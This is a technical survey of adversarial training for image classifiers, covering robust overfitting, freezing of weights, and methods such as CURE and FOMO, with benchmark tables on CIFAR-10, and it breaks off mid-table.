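# Adversarial training that updates only part of a network: freezing, parameter budgets and overfitting

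## Adversarial training, robust overfitting and what freezing changes

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. Even when an image classifier does well on ordinary photographs, someone with access to the network can compute a change to the pixels that is too small for a person to notice but flips the predicted label. Adversarial training produces these altered images, called adversarial examples, throughout training and fits the network to them, with their correct labels, instead of to the originals.

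Adversarial training makes a network less accurate on ordinary images than standard training does. When it runs long, the network's resistance to attack also declines on new images, even as it keeps improving on the training images. Several research groups have tried to reduce one or both problems by freezing most of the weights, or holding them at their current values, and training only a few layers, a scattered few per cent of the weights, or a small set of added parameters. The natural comparison is full-parameter adversarial training, which updates every weight and whose results depend heavily on when training stops.

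### The objective and the attack

Ordinary training looks for weights that make a loss small on the training images. Adversarial training puts a worst case inside that search:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The perturbation $\delta_i$ may change every colour value of every pixel by at most $\epsilon$. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. The usual limit for it is $\epsilon = 8/255$, or 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale.

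Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts from a random perturbation and repeats one step:

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\,\epsilon]}\Big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The sign keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and clipping moves any value that has changed by more than the limit back to the limit. Training commonly uses ten steps of 2/255. The optimiser then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

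Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a named attack has perturbed them. The choice of attack matters because an attack may not reach the inner maximum, so a damaging perturbation may exist even if PGD finds none. PGD also needs an informative gradient, and some early defences looked strong only because they made the gradient uninformative.

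Papers therefore report AutoAttack alongside PGD. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) lists its three kinds of attack as APGD, FAB and Square Attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack uses random search without gradients. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) says AutoAttack is widely considered the most reliable benchmark in the field.

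A reader cannot convert PGD accuracy into AutoAttack accuracy by subtracting a constant, because the gap between them varies. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, used five methods to train "student" networks to imitate the outputs of already robust "teacher" networks. With one teacher, the students averaged 42.5% under PGD-20 (PGD with 20 steps) and 40.7% under AutoAttack, a gap of 1.8 points. With another, they averaged 55.0% and 50.6%, a gap of 4.4 points. PGD stays in use mainly because it takes little enough compute to run after every epoch (one pass through the training set).

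### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) made the late-stage decline in robustness a research problem with *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They repeated a well-known CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide ResNet, a common image classifier with enlarged layers. They cut the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) tenfold at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error reached its minimum of 43.2% just after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on three other image datasets too. In ordinary training, by contrast, people train for as long as they can, since test performance usually keeps improving or at least holds.

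Their remedy was early stopping, which means keeping the checkpoint (the saved weights) from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. Choosing the checkpoint on the test images would leak information, so they also tried choosing it on 1,000 held-out training images. On ResNet-18, a smaller network, this gave 46.9% robust error, against 46.7% for the best checkpoint overall.

Much of the apparent progress over plain adversarial training disappeared once plain training was stopped early. TRADES, a 2019 method that balances a loss on clean images against a penalty for changing the prediction under attack, had reported 43.4% robust error. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 42.3% with the same architecture and attack, while TRADES trained to the end rose to 50.6%. (Rice and colleagues' own, slightly stronger version of PGD raised the 42.3% to 43.2%, so results labelled "PGD"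 do not all come from the same test.) Rice and colleagues also tried weight penalties and two ways of altering the training images, but none of these alone improved significantly on early stopping. Adding unlabelled images from outside CIFAR-10 lowered the best checkpoint's robust error to 40.2%, but helped only when combined with early stopping.

Rice and colleagues varied the width of the Wide ResNet and found robust overfitting at every width they tried, with a substantial gap between the best and last checkpoints. Doubling the usual width lowered robust test error to 41.8% at the best checkpoint and 48.8% at the last, which left a gap of seven points.

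Robust overfitting is a separate problem from catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks when training uses a one-step attack.

### How far it persists

Robust overfitting still occurs in standard adversarial training. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 108 and then declined, though it declined less with a perturbation limit of 2/255. Lee and Chung (2026) report the same early peak and later decline in their 200-epoch runs.

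More elaborate training methods can nearly eliminate robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) added synthetic images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to CIFAR-10. Without them, AutoAttack accuracy fell from 54.4% at the best epoch to 45.3% at the last. With 100,000 synthetic images the drop was 5.4 points, and with 500,000 there was no drop and accuracy was much higher, at 62.8%. Distillation from a suitable teacher can also reduce overfitting. In Lee and Chung's experiments, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 7.2 points by the end of training with one teacher and 0.5 with the other. So even if freezing narrows the gap in plain adversarial training, other methods already close it when a generator or suitable teacher is available.

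### Memorisation, and a puzzle about size

Most explanations of robust overfitting involve memorisation, and networks have the capacity for it. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the CIFAR-10 training images completely random labels, and a Wide ResNet trained with TRADES still fitted almost all of the perturbed images. Plain PGD training failed to converge on the same task, which they attributed to unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity.

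Researchers agree less about which training images cause robust overfitting. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images. When the learning rate dropped, robust accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images did not change. Removing hard images from training improved robustness.

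Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) seem to contradict this in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*. Deleting images with a small adversarial loss removed the overfitting, while deleting those with a large loss did not help. But they traced most of the harm to images whose loss had become small only after the learning-rate cut, and some of these may be the hard images that Lee and colleagues saw the network memorise. Not all of them can be, because deleting large-loss images just before the decline should then have prevented it. In a follow-up experiment in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) found that leaving small-loss images in the training set unperturbed did not stop the decline, but removing them largely did. This suggests that the images themselves matter more than their perturbations.

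Lee and Chung connect memorisation to network size. They trained 60 models of each architecture and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified under attack, even at each model's best epoch. Out of 50,000 images, there were 8,979 for MobileNet-V2, a compact network, 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a large Wide ResNet. When they put more of these "unlearnable" images into ResNet-18's training set, overfitting got worse. Their explanation is that a network without usable features for an image can lower its loss on that image only by fitting noise specific to it, and this noise then interferes with what the network has learned properly.

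A smaller network has fewer weights to memorise with, but it still overfits, and on Lee and Chung's account it has more images that it can only memorise. This makes it harder to explain why freezing weights, which shrinks the trainable part of a network, should reduce overfitting.

### The masked update

Freezing changes one line of the training procedure. Let $m$ be a list with one entry per weight, 1 for a trainable weight and 0 for a frozen one. The update becomes

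$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{adv}}(\theta)\big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the loss on the perturbed images, $\eta$ the learning rate, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The share of ones in $m$ is the trainable fraction. The measure that decides where the ones go is the selection rule, which may work on whole layers or single weights, once at the start or repeatedly. Methods that add parameters, such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation, which trains a product of two small matrices beside a frozen one), fit the formula if one counts the additions as part of $\theta$. In practice the mask has to cover the entire update, because an optimiser that also shrinks all weights a little at each step would otherwise keep moving the frozen ones.

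The network $f(x) = w_2 w_1 x$, with $w_1 = 2$ frozen and $w_2 = 0.5$ trainable, illustrates how adversarial training works when some weights are frozen. The input is $x = 1$, the target is $y = 2$, the loss is the squared loss $\tfrac12(f(x)-y)^2$, and the perturbation limit is 0.1.

1. The network outputs 1, which is too low. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is $(f(x)-y)\,w_2 w_1 = -1$, so the attack lowers the input to 0.9. The output drops to 0.9 and the loss rises from 0.5 to 0.605.
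2. At the perturbed input, the gradient is $-0.495$ for $w_1$ and $-1.98$ for $w_2$.
3. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the mask $(0, 1)$, $w_2$ moves to 0.698 and $w_1$ stays at 2. Full-parameter training would also have moved $w_1$, to about 2.05.

The first step, the attack, still uses the frozen weight, because it computes how the input affects the loss through every layer, trainable or not. Freezing therefore may not save time. Adversarial training takes about ten times as much computation as ordinary training, according to *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), because it repeats a multi-step attack for every batch of images. A ten-step attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the whole network, and the weight update needs one more. Freezing can shorten only the backward half of that eleventh pass, so it saves less than a tenth of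 the computation. Training only part of the network can still be faster if it needs fewer epochs, and it usually saves memory.

The formula also suggests a possible answer to the puzzle about size. A Wide ResNet with nine tenths of its weights frozen differs from a network a tenth as large because it still computes with all its weights, including any features the frozen ones acquired earlier. Training can change only the remaining tenth. Freezing may therefore preserve features that a small network lacks while reducing the network's freedom to memorise. This is not guaranteed, however, since a tenth of a ResNet-18 is still about 1.1 million weights, or 22 for every training image in CIFAR-10.

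Another possibility is that freezing only slows the fitting, so that the run ends before the decline begins. Rice and colleagues saw no decline when they trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES, without freezing, on a shortened 100-epoch schedule. They thought this was probably because the schedule effectively stopped training early, with the smaller architecture also contributing. Distinguishing a slower method from a better one requires a longer run or a comparison at equal training loss.

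### Two questions and two checkpoints

Claims for partial training tend to conflate two benefits, less robust overfitting and less loss of clean accuracy, but a method can deliver either without the other. Judging either benefit requires both the baseline's last checkpoint and its best one, which has the highest robust accuracy during training, because the baseline changes considerably between them.

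| Full-parameter training run | Robust accuracy, best → last | Clean accuracy, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD (Rice and colleagues) | 56.8% → 48.6% | 86.1% → 86.6% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD (Rice and colleagues) | 28.1% → 21.4% | 52.7% → 54.1% |
| ImageNet, PGD (Rice and colleagues) | 37.3% → 14.5% | 63.0% → 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, no synthetic images (*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*) | 54.6% → 44.9% | 84.4% → 82.2% |

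Robust overfitting is measured by the drop in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last. A paper that compares only last checkpoints can show a gain of eight points on CIFAR-10 for a method that does no more than early stopping. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, reports both checkpoints. Its method, BETA-AT, performs about as well as the usual algorithms at the best checkpoint and much better at the last, so its advantage comes from avoiding the decline rather than reaching a higher peak.

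A small drop is not necessarily a good result. When Rice and colleagues used large penalties on the weights, the training and test curves matched almost perfectly, but the final robust error was worse. Freezing too much of a network could produce the same flat curve.

Clean accuracy should also be reported at both checkpoints, because in the table it rises slightly after the robust peak in two runs and falls in the other two. A new method can appear to gain a point or two of clean accuracy simply because it is compared with the baseline checkpoint where clean accuracy is lower. Clean accuracy also means little without robust accuracy beside it. For example, if a network trained on clean images is completely frozen, adversarial training leaves its clean accuracy unchanged but adds no robustness.

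Public rankings can't replace a baseline that a paper leaves out. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) points out that entries on RobustBench, the main leaderboard, differ in architecture, training budget and use of synthetic images. Any of these differences can outweigh the effect of a mask.

### Standard and robust starts

Partial methods start from either a network trained on clean data (a standard start) or one that has already been adversarially trained (a robust start). The same mask can help from one start and fail from the other, because the frozen weights come from different training.

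When adversarial training starts from a standardly trained network, the frozen layers support high clean accuracy but provide almost no robustness. In the two-weight example, the frozen $w_1 = 2$ turns a perturbation of 0.1 into a shift of 0.2 before the trainable weight is applied, and no choice of $w_2$ can reduce that shift without shrinking the signal equally. A real network has many paths, and later layers can learn to ignore the most fragile ones, but they can use only what the frozen layers pass forward. From this starting point, the experiment measures how much of a network has to change before it becomes robust.

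When the starting network has already been made robust, the test is whether further training can increase that robustness, or recover clean accuracy without reducing it. The result depends heavily on the starting checkpoint. A network taken from the end of a long run has already lost several points of robust accuracy to overfitting, so some of the later gain may only be recovery of that loss. The total compute should also include the earlier training.

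A model that is already robust can still overfit with further adversarial training. On ImageNet, Rice and colleagues started from publicly released robust models and continued training every weight at a low learning rate. Robust error against perturbations of up to 4/255 fell from 66.4% to 62.7%, then rose to an average of 85.5% over the last five epochs, with large swings between them. The early 3.7-point improvement came without any freezing, so a partial method that reports a gain of that size from a robust start needs a control that trains every weight from the same starting weights for the same number of further epochs.

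## CURE: freezing blocks, then single weights, of a naturally trained ResNet

Some of a network's weights may not need to change when training moves from clean images to perturbed ones. Gowda, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *Conserve-Update-Revise to Cure Generalization and Robustness Trade-off in Adversarial Training*, looked for those weights in a ResNet-18 trained on clean images. They first froze whole blocks, then built CURE, a method that freezes single weights and chooses them again at every training step. CURE's runs ended with no fall in robust accuracy, but CURE also changes adversarial training in ways other than freezing weights, and several methods that update every weight come close to the same result.

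### Freezing whole blocks

A ResNet-18 consists mainly of four blocks of convolutional layers followed by a linear classifier. Gowda and colleagues trained one on clean CIFAR-10 images, reset chosen blocks to random weights, and trained only those blocks adversarially. They named each run after the blocks it updated. In U-23, for example, blocks 2 and 3 started from random weights, while block 1, block 4 and the classifier kept their weights from clean training. The other runs updated each block alone, blocks 1 and 2, blocks 3 and 4, blocks 1 to 3, or blocks 2 to 4.

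Training only block 1 lowered both clean and robust accuracy, while training later blocks did less damage. U-23 did best, with higher clean and robust accuracy than full-parameter adversarial training. Its robust accuracy also stayed fairly stable over a long run, whereas the baseline's rose and then fell. Updating only block 1, block 2 or both also reduced overfitting but gave lower accuracy, while U-34 overfitted. Gowda and colleagues concluded that frozen early layers help later ones adapt, and that the middle layers offer the best balance.

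The blocks also differ greatly in size, which complicates that conclusion. In the standard ResNet-18 layout, each block has about four times as many weights as the one before it:

| Blocks updated | Share of all weights | Behaviour in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | less overfitting, low accuracy |
| 2 | 5% | less overfitting, low accuracy |
| 1 and 2 | 6% | less overfitting, low accuracy |
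| 2 and 3 | 23% | fairly stable, competitive accuracy |
| 3 and 4 | 94% | overfits |

In these runs, overfitting increases with both the trainable fraction and depth. U-23 may have done well because its blocks are in the middle, or because a quarter of the weights is a good amount to train. Separating these explanations would require runs that train the same number of weights at different depths. Other groups have tested the role of early and late layers more directly.

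Resetting the trainable blocks erases whatever they had learned from clean images, so the runs do not measure how those weights adapt. It also gives the blocks an extra task. In U-23, two random blocks have to learn to turn the output of block 1 into something that a frozen block 4 can use. Gowda and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without the reset. Accuracy was slightly higher in some settings and the overall pattern was the same, so resetting does not explain the ranking. They reported only accuracy for this control, not how it changed during training, so it is unknown whether U-23 would still have a stable curve without the reset.

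### How CURE chooses its weights

CURE replaces the hand-picked blocks with a score for every weight. Training starts from the clean-trained network and repeats these steps for each batch:

1. A ten-step attack perturbs the images within the usual limit of 8/255. It maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the network's predictions for the clean and perturbed images.
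2. The main loss adds the classification loss on the clean images to that same divergence: $L_{\mathrm{adv}} = \ell(x) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\delta)\big)$. TRADES uses the same two terms.
3. Each weight $w$ gets a score called Robust Gradient Prominence (RGP), which combines the sizes of its gradients on clean and perturbed images:

$$\mathrm{RGP}(w) = \alpha\left|\frac{\partial \ell(x)}{\partial w}\right| + (1-\alpha)\left|\frac{\partial \ell(x+\delta)}{\partial w}\right|$$

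4. With a probability of 20%, a second copy of the network, the revision model, moves slightly towards the current weights: $\theta_{\mathrm{rev}} \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_{\mathrm{rev}} + 0.001\,\theta$. It is therefore a running average of past weights.
5. A consistency loss penalises the network for disagreeing with the revision model on the clean images and on the perturbed ones. This loss, multiplied by a constant $\gamma$, joins the main loss.
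6. In each layer, the gradients of the $p$ per cent of weights with the lowest scores become zero, and the optimiser updates the rest.

On CIFAR-10, Gowda and colleagues set $p$ to 30 for ResNet-18, 20 for PreAct ResNet-18 (a variant with its operations in a different order) and 50 for WideResNet-34-10, so between half and four fifths of the weights can change at each step. Unlike SAFT, which fixes its mask before training, CURE changes the frozen set from batch to batch, so almost any weight can change at some point in the run.

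Take a layer with four weights and the WideResNet settings, $\alpha = 0.3$ and $p = 50$, and suppose that the learning rate is 0.1:

| Weight | Gradient size, clean | Gradient size, perturbed | RGP | Gradient of full loss | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| $w_2$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 | −0.40 | +0.04 |
| $w_3$ | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.20 | none |
| $w_4$ | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | none |

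The score of $w_1$ is $0.3 \times 0.10 + 0.7 \times 0.60 = 0.45$. $w_3$ and $w_4$ have the two lowest scores, so they are not updated. Without the mask, they would have changed by −0.02 and −0.003.

CURE's rule freezes the weights whose small changes barely affect either loss. In the example, it leaves $w_2$ trainable, even though $w_2$ has by far the largest effect on the clean loss. Gowda and colleagues describe the frozen weights as conserving knowledge from clean images, but the clean images in the loss probably protect clean accuracy more than the mask does.

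The mask is also milder than "30% frozen" suggests, because weights with small gradients would have moved little anyway. If the gradients in a layer were normally distributed and the score ranked them by size, the lowest 30% would account for only about 1.5% of the squared length of the update, and the lowest half for about 7%. The masked weights may still move, because the published algorithm zeroes only their gradients, and momentum and weight decay can also change them.

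CURE does not save computation either. The scores need an extra pass through the network, the consistency loss needs predictions from the revision model, and the clean training is an additional step.

### Best and last checkpoints

Gowda and colleagues compared the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10:

| Network and method | AutoAttack accuracy, best → last | Clean accuracy, best → last |
|---|---|---|
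| PreAct ResNet-18, standard adversarial training | 48.21% → 42.46% | 82.50% → 83.99% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, TRADES | 49.03% → 46.80% | 81.19% → 82.48% |
| PreAct ResNet-18, CURE | 50.23% → 50.23% | 86.54% → 86.54% |
| WideResNet-34-10, standard adversarial training | 53.42% → 48.22% | 85.90% → 86.63% |
| WideResNet-34-10, CURE | 52.10% → 52.10% | 87.05% → 87.05% |

On PreAct ResNet-18, CURE beats the early-stopped baseline by 2.0 points of robust accuracy and 4.0 points of clean accuracy. On WideResNet-34-10, its robust accuracy is 3.9 points higher than that of the baseline's last checkpoint. Compared with the baseline's best checkpoint, which early stopping would keep, CURE has 1.3 points less robust accuracy and 1.2 points more clean accuracy.

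The paper's main comparison makes CURE look better, with an apparent lead of eight points over standard adversarial training on WideResNet-34-10 under AutoAttack. But it lists standard adversarial training at 44.0%, which is below even the last checkpoint in the table above. Gowda and colleagues took baseline results from earlier papers, whose training settings may differ. They also rank methods by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy. CURE ranks first on WideResNet-34-10 when they measure robustness with C&W, another multi-step attack. With AutoAttack, the harmonic mean is 65.19 for CURE and 65.17 for TRADES, and two other methods score higher.

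CURE's two checkpoints match because its last epoch was also its best. Gowda and colleagues report that its robust accuracy rose throughout training, so it might still have declined with more epochs. Whether it would have depends largely on the learning rate. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues found that the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images stayed close to zero for 100 epochs of ordinary adversarial training, and widened only after the first cut in the learning rate.

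The instructions that Gowda and colleagues published with their code leave their training schedule unclear. Both the paper and the instructions give 200 epochs and a weight decay of 0.005, but the example settings in the instructions are 120 epochs, a weight decay of 0.0007 and a scheduler set to "None". If "None" means that the learning rate never fell, ordinary adversarial training might not have overfitted much in 120 epochs either. The weight decay of 0.005, if they used it, is ten times what Zhang and colleagues used, and Rice and colleagues had already found that strong weight penalties bring the training and test curves together.

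### What the mask contributes

Gowda and colleagues tested the mask and the revision stage separately on ResNet-18:

| Mask | Revision | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 82.41% | 52.76% | 48.37% |
| yes | no | 81.27% | 53.20% | 49.06% |
| no | yes | 83.28% | 51.57% | 47.35% |
| yes | yes | 86.76% | 54.90% | 49.69% |

The mask alone raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.7 points and lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The revision stage alone raised clean accuracy by 0.9 points and lowered robust accuracy by 1.0. If these effects simply added up, CURE would reach 82.1% clean and 48.0% robust accuracy. It reached 86.8% and 49.7%, so most of the improvement appears only when both parts are present. Gowda and colleagues call this synergy but did not test what causes it.

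Even the mask's 0.7 points are uncertain. The first row's figures all match those for TRADES in the main comparison, so that row is probably a published TRADES result rather than a run of CURE with both parts switched off. TRADES also weights its loss differently from CURE. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023) uses the original TRADES settings, which multiply the divergence term by six, while CURE's published formula multiplies it by one. A smaller multiplier generally favours clean accuracy over robustness.

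The ablation gives one result per row instead of separate results for the best and last checkpoints, so it cannot show whether the mask alone reduces robust overfitting, the effect the block experiment was supposed to explain. It also has no random mask of the same size, so any benefit could come from the RGP score or from freezing any 30% of the weights.

Gowda and colleagues also varied the settings of full CURE. Freezing 10% of the weights instead of 30% lowered clean accuracy from 86.8% to 85.2% and raised PGD-20 accuracy from 54.9% to 55.7%. Freezing more weights therefore improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness, the opposite of the mask's effect by itself. Halving the weight of the consistency loss in the revision stage lowered PGD-20 accuracy by 1.8 points and clean accuracy by 0.5, so it affected robustness more than the change in freezing did.

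CURE also depends on its clean-trained start, but clean pretraining alone does not explain its results. Gowda and colleagues gave standard adversarial training and TRADES the same kind of start, with every weight trainable. TRADES reached 80.9% clean and 50.8% PGD-20 accuracy, both lower than in the main comparison, and standard adversarial training reached only 43.9% under PGD-20. A faster version of CURE replaces the pretraining with a short warm-up on clean images and fits all training into the usual number of epochs. With training time similar to that of TRADES, CURE's advantage shrank to about one point of clean accuracy (83.5% against 82.4%) and almost nothing in AutoAttack accuracy (48.5% against 48.4%).

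Results on CIFAR-100 also favour clean accuracy. Full CURE improved on TRADES by 2.8 points there, but by only 0.4 under AutoAttack.

### Similar curves without freezing

Part of CURE's stability could come from its main loss function. In the checkpoint comparison, TRADES dropped 2.2 points between its best and last checkpoints, while standard adversarial training dropped 5.8. Wu and colleagues found almost the same difference on ResNet-18, with drops of 1.9 and 5.6 points. Switching to a TRADES-style loss can thus remove around three fifths of the decline without freezing any weights.

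Distillation can remove most of the remaining robust overfitting. In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues smoothed the network's outputs with distillation and self-training. In Gowda and colleagues' comparison on PreAct ResNet-18, the accuracy of Chen and Zhang's method under AutoAttack fell only from 49.87% to 49.72%, while its clean accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.4%.

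*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) isolates the effect of distillation more cleanly, using the same architecture with all weights trainable. The teacher is an earlier, adversarially trained copy of the network, and the student learns from a mixture of the teacher's predicted probabilities and the true label. Standard adversarial training fell by 5.9 points between its best and last checkpoints. Distillation with fixed settings cut this drop to 2.4 points. Choosing the mixture and the softness of the predictions on validation images cut it to 0.25, and final accuracy was 48.8% under AutoAttack and 84.5% on clean images. The paper's proposed explanation is that a perturbed image no longer fits its original label perfectly, so training a network to predict that label with certainty partly fits it to noise. Lee and Chung's results varied greatly with the teacher, and *Sample-wise Adaptive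 Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) links robust overfitting to teachers with overconfident predictions.

Zhang and colleagues propose the method closest to CURE's revision stage. As in CURE, the teacher is a running average of the network's weights with a factor of 0.999. A consistency loss pulls the network's predictions on perturbed images towards the teacher's predictions on clean ones. On ResNet-18, the method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.0% to 50.8% and left clean accuracy unchanged at 83.6%. It also reduced the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images at the end of training from 42 points to 17. The gap hardly changed when they removed the averaging and kept the consistency loss, so they attribute the reduction to the loss.

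This makes the revision stage a plausible source of CURE's flat curve, but the evidence is not conclusive. In CURE's ablation, revision without the mask lowered AutoAttack accuracy by a point, whereas Zhang and colleagues gained 1.6 points when they added their version to TRADES. Zhang and colleagues penalise squared differences with a weight of 30, starting at the first learning-rate cut, while CURE uses KL divergence with a weight of 1 from the start. CURE also compares the two models on the same image, clean with clean and perturbed with perturbed. Its weaker version may improve accuracy only when combined with the mask, or the ablation's borrowed baseline may obscure its benefit.

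Weight averaging without a consistency loss is less reliable. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that averaging raised robust accuracy and kept it at that level for about 25 epochs, so the exact stopping point matters less. Wu and colleagues gained 1.1 points of AutoAttack accuracy on ResNet-18 and 1.9 on WideResNet-34-10 by averaging alone. But in *Enhancing Adversarial Training via Reweighting Optimization Trajectory* (2023), averaging scored 1.2 points higher than early stopping on CIFAR-10 and 5.5 points lower on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

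That last paper also contains some evidence for treating blocks differently. Its method learns what fraction of each of the network's recent updates to keep, using 1,000 held-out training images. Keeping none of a block's update has the same effect as freezing the block for that period. On CIFAR-10, choosing a separate fraction for each block gave 49.0% AutoAttack accuracy on PreAct ResNet-18, against 48.4% with one fraction for the whole network. On WideResNet-34-10, the accuracies were 53.9% and 52.9%. These gains of 0.6 and 1.0 points came with a selection rule that measures robustness directly on unseen images instead of inferring a weight's importance from its gradient.

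## Whether early or late layers cause robust overfitting

When Gowda and colleagues trained one part of a ResNet-18 at a time, the last two blocks overfitted and the middle two stayed fairly stable, but the last two also hold four times as many weights as the middle two. In other experiments that altered the training of one part of a network, robust overfitting came mostly from the late layers, while robustness itself depended mostly on the early ones. Both can be true, because the layers that stop a perturbation from growing need not be the ones that memorise training images. Which layers to freeze therefore depends on whether the starting network is already robust.

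### Regularising and resetting the late layers

In *On Intriguing Layer-Wise Properties of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Nguyen, Yu and colleagues (2024) examined how each layer of a network affects robust overfitting. They found that the overfitting is mostly related to how training optimises the later part of the network. They therefore proposed robust adversarial training (RAT), which updates the front of the network as usual in each batch and adds regularisation when it updates the rest. They built two versions and report that RAT can eliminate robust overfitting and make the network more robust than standard adversarial training does. RAT does not freeze any layers, but regularising the late layers strongly enough to stop their weights changing would amount to freezing them.

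Ramkumar, Zonooz and Arani (2024), in *The Effectiveness of Random Forgetting for Robust Generalization*, instead erase part of what the late layers have learned. Their method is called FOMO, short for "Forget to Mitigate Overfitting". On a PreAct ResNet-18 it works as follows:

1. The whole network trains adversarially until epoch 105, just after the first cut in the learning rate, when robust overfitting usually begins.
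2. A random 3.5% of the weights in blocks 3 and 4 then get new random values.
3. All the weights, old and new, train for five epochs before the next reset.
4. Before each reset, a second copy of the network, the stable model, moves slightly towards the current weights. A consistency loss pulls the network's predictions towards those of the stable model, as in CURE, which Zonooz and Arani also helped to develop. The stable model is the one that FOMO keeps for use after training.

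If each reset picks its weights independently, about half of the weights in blocks 3 and 4 get new values at least once by epoch 200. Ramkumar and colleagues added the parts of the method one by one on CIFAR-10:

| Method | PGD-20 accuracy, best → last | AutoAttack accuracy, best → last |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.32% → 44.44% | 47.72% → 42.60% |
| with resets | 52.32% → 48.86% | 47.72% → 44.63% |
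| with resets and stable model | 55.41% → 52.80% | 50.89% → 49.30% |
| with resets, stable model and consistency loss | 56.68% → 56.46% | 51.37% → 51.28% |

The resets alone removed 56% of the decline in robust accuracy under PGD-20 and 40% under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy at the best checkpoint stayed the same to two decimal places, presumably because it peaked before the first reset.

Most of the remaining gain came with the stable model, though it seems to need the resets. In a separate comparison, weight averaging without resets ended at 43.8% under AutoAttack, 1.2 points above standard training, while averaging with resets ended 6.7 points above it. As published, the procedure updates the average only once per reset, with a factor of 0.999, so after 19 resets the stable model would still consist almost entirely of its starting weights. Its accuracy would barely change, whatever happened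 to the network in training. The actual runs probably updated it more often, since such a slow average could hardly have gained three points at its best checkpoint.

Ramkumar and colleagues reset half of the weights in one block at a time to decide where to apply the resets. Resetting early blocks lowered robust test accuracy but did not limit robust training accuracy, so the gap between the two grew. Resetting block 3 or block 4 limited robust training accuracy and narrowed the gap. They attribute this to late layers having more capacity to memorise and early layers having more general features.

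As in CURE's block runs, the late blocks may matter only because they are larger. Half of block 4 is about 38% of the network's weights, while half of block 1 is less than 1%. But size cannot explain the damage from the early resets, which changed very few weights.

### The early layers' part in robustness

Bakiskan, Cekic and Madhow (2022), in *Early Layers Are More Important For Adversarial Robustness*, use a method they call partial adversarial training to measure how much each layer contributes to robustness. They train a whole network, either on clean images or adversarially, and split it at some layer. They then freeze one side, reset the other to random weights, and retrain the reset side, again either on clean images or adversarially. Repeating this for every layer shows how robustness changes as the adversarially trained part grows.

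The experiments used CIFAR-10 and two convolutional networks, a ResNet with 11.2 million weights and a VGG (an older design without shortcut connections) with 14.7 million. The attack used 100 PGD steps within the usual limit. With every layer adversarially trained, the ResNet reached 84.0% clean and 48.4% robust accuracy. The table gives the ResNet's results when the frozen side, front or back, came from clean training. "Front" includes the first convolutional layer, and "back" includes the classifier.

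| Split | Front retrained adversarially: share of weights, clean / robust accuracy | Back retrained adversarially: share of weights, clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| before block 2 | 1%, 17.0% / 13.6% | 99%, 83.0% / 43.1% |
| before block 3 | 6%, 52.0% / 29.8% | 94%, 72.5% / 17.5% |
| before block 4 | 25%, 78.6% / 45.8% | 75%, failed to learn |

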